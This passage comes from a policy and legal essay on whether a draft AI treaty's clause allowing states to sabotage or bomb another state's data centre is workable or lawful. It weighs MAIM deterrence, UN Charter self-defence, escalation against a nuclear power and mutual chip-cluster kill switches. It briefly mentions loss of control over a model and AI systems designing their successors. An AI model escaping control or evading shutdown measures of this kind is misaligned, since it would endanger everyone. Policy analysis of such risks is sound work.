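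Article XII also applies to countries that never joined, and the November version adds that a country can still be targeted after it leaves. However, a treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not accepted them. If P never joined, it has promised nothing and could respond as it would to any other attack. The promise therefore does not bind the states that have refused inspections, which are probably the most likely targets.

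It would still bar the other members from punishing the attacker, and Article I forbids them to impede reasonable measures against development in non-member states. But a member with a defence pact with P would have made two conflicting promises, and I expect most governments would keep their promise to the ally.

### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

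*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a government has good reason not to seek sole control of superintelligence if it expects rivals to sabotage the project. A state with such control might develop weapons that could defeat even a nuclear arsenal, and its rivals could not rely on its assurances that it would use this power peacefully. They would therefore disrupt the project before it succeeded, which they are able to do because large AI projects are hard to hide and poorly protected.

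If this is right, P would restrain D out of fear of P's rivals. No inspector would have to prove a breach, and P's veto would be useless. But the rivals would be acting to protect themselves rather than to enforce the agreed training limit. Hendrycks and Khoja place the danger point at fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. D's training run could far exceed the limit without coming near that point, and P's rivals might then leave it alone.

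MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. AI is taking over research gradually, so there may be no clear moment to act. Even if there were one, a foreign government would struggle to recognise it. Sabotage would also probably delay a project rather than end it. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued, but more slowly.

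Delay alone would not deter D. If sabotage interrupted its work for three months, D would lose about $3 billion of the $12 billion a year that the breach is worth. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a stronger version of this objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who point out that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learn to resist covert sabotage, the threat would depend on missiles alone.

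Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even when it doesn't stop a project, because the rival has to spend money on protection and may avoid the riskiest methods. They expect autonomous research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also don't think deterrence needs an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the limit.

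The two sides are closer than they look, because both would need something like the inspection that D refused. Hendrycks and Khoja say a minimal version of their scheme needs no new treaty, but they concede that the more stable versions include verification and enforcement. MIRI wants the threshold set much earlier, at chip production or large concentrations of chips, where outsiders can see whether someone has crossed it.

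### Whether self-defence can justify an attack

The UN Charter bans force between states except in self-defence or with Security Council authorisation, which P's veto rules out. Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Article XII of the draft relies on this exception, on the grounds that the speed and scale of the threat may require states to act pre-emptively. According to the draft's annotations, its writers are "not well-versed in international law".

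Even if superintelligence endangers every state, a state that used force to stop it would have to show that building it counts as an armed attack. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force do, and training a model uses no force against anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance can be considered an act of war, and that norms will adapt as officials grasp the danger. The claim about norms is a prediction about future law, and the claim about dominance applies only to a state that wants to dominate others. If D lost control of its model, that would be a terrible accident but not an attack by P.

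Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, criticises the law on military force for focusing on how wars start and how states fight them, while neglecting the technology states develop in peacetime. This neglect helps explain why Article 51 fits AI so badly. But the ban on force still applies despite the gap in the rules on developing technology.

The defenders could argue instead that an attack is imminent. Many lawyers accept self-defence shortly before an attack if the need is instant and overwhelming and leaves no time for deliberation, a test that dates from the *Caroline* incident of 1837. A training run that lasts 150 days leaves plenty of time for deliberation. Some American and British officials have supported a looser reading, under which a state may act if this is its last chance to prevent the attack. The willing states would still need evidence that P or D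 was going to attack somebody, and a dangerous model is not evidence of that.

Writing about Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025, Naderi rejects even the narrower exception and argues that pre-emptive force is unlawful without an actual armed attack. He says a limited set of mostly Western writings and military manuals cited one another until the exception looked like accepted law. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* finds that neither Charter exception covered the American strikes on Iran in 2026. The closest case to D's may be Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor to prevent Iraq from building nuclear weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned that attack as a violation of the Charter.

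Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, describes another doctrine, the controversial claim that a state may use force against a private group abroad if the group's host government is "unwilling or unable" to deal with it. P is plainly unwilling to deal with D, which is a private company. But the doctrine applies only after the group has carried out an armed attack, and D has done no more than train a model and turn inspectors away.

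#### Whether a treaty could supply the missing right

If P had joined the book's treaty, the attacker could argue that P had consented in advance to force on its territory. Consent can make such force lawful. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the Union intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. But the Union's assembly must decide to intervene, whereas Article XII of the book's treaty lets a single state decide. P would also try to withdraw its consent as soon as it saw an attack coming, and lawyers disagree about whether it could.

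If P had not joined the treaty, the members could not give one another a right to attack it. The UN Charter takes priority over other treaties, and most lawyers regard the ban on aggression as a rule that no treaty can override. At most, Article XII would show how the members interpret self-defence.

Sabotage that causes no physical damage is easier to defend, since it may not count as force. If P had joined and then broken its obligations, a state might justify the sabotage as a countermeasure. However, it would normally have to warn P first, which would give up the secrecy a covert operation needs.

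### Escalation, uncertain evidence and pretexts

States have begun to attack data centres in wartime. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and that a third, in Bahrain, was damaged. It describes this as probably the first direct military attack on one of the giant American cloud companies. A legal analysis in Just Security concludes that Iran's bombardment undeniably started an armed conflict with both host countries. Bombing D's data centre would likewise start an armed conflict with P, however narrow the aim.

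MIRI replies that states which understand the danger may attack anyway, and that its agreement is meant to prevent this by giving them inspections, dispute procedures and sanctions to use first. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that if leaders understood how dangerous a race was for everyone, the prospect of conflict alone might be enough to enforce a treaty. *The Closing Window* (2026) acknowledges that leaders may be unwilling to commit to force, but argues that those worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. This seems too quick, because leaders might accept the expense of restraining a company at home but not the risk that a nuclear power they attacked would destroy their cities.

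The evidence against D is also far too weak for such a decision. Investigators might be unable to tell from outside how many of D's chips were serving customers, so the run may have been legal. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. They attribute this danger to the race itself and want more transparency to reduce it. MIRI finds their argument circular, because a state is supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage but needs the inspections to know when sabotage is justified.

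A rival with its own AI industry would gain from destroying D's chips even if D had not broken the limit, whether the rival attacked by mistake or on a pretext. Article XII's ban on pretexts and its public statement would make a false case somewhat harder to sustain, but in 2003 the United States and Britain made a detailed public case for invading Iraq based on weapons that did not exist. The drafters could at least restrict use of the article to states that have opened their own data centres to inspectors.

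### When the data centre is in a nuclear-armed state

Scher and colleagues support Article XII with precedents from Iraq and Iran, including Stuxnet, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. Those attacks were meant to stop Iraq and Iran from getting nuclear weapons, which P already has. The American government considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China's first test in 1964, but decided against it even though China had no nuclear weapons yet.

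Because P is a great power, most of the willing states could not carry out such an attack or survive the response. Every member would have the right to attack, but only two or three great powers could use it. These are P's main rivals, whose motives P would trust least. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' work.

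A rough calculation with invented figures shows why people who accept the same facts can disagree completely about an attack on D's data centre. Suppose the attack carried a 1% chance of a nuclear war that killed 500 million people, which is an expected 5 million deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the attack would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 1,600 to save more lives than it took, on average. Someone who thinks D's run has a 1% chance of ending humanity would find the attack easily justified, while someone who puts the chance at one in a million would find it indefensible.

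Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk of extinction from future AI at around 10%, but that figure covers all future AI, not a single company's system. An attack that only delayed D would also remove only part of the risk, since P could rebuild the data centre and would have good reason to guard it better. The case against D consists of a refused inspection and a disputed estimate, which come nowhere near showing that an attack would make anyone safer.

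*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, recommends that the US government rehearse when and how it might try to keep China from building AI that matches people at most tasks. A passage from the report quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describes air strikes as the most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation, although the article presents the report as a call for them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead proposes deterring conflict over AI by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, without disrupting American technological progress.

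Scher and colleagues also mention a substitute for force that P could accept in advance. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's large chip clusters that would let either side permanently shut down the other's. This would avoid the need for bombing, but each side would have to trust the other not to use the switches in an unrelated quarrel. The switches would have to be in place before D started its run. According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. That channel would be the obvious place to raise the proposal.
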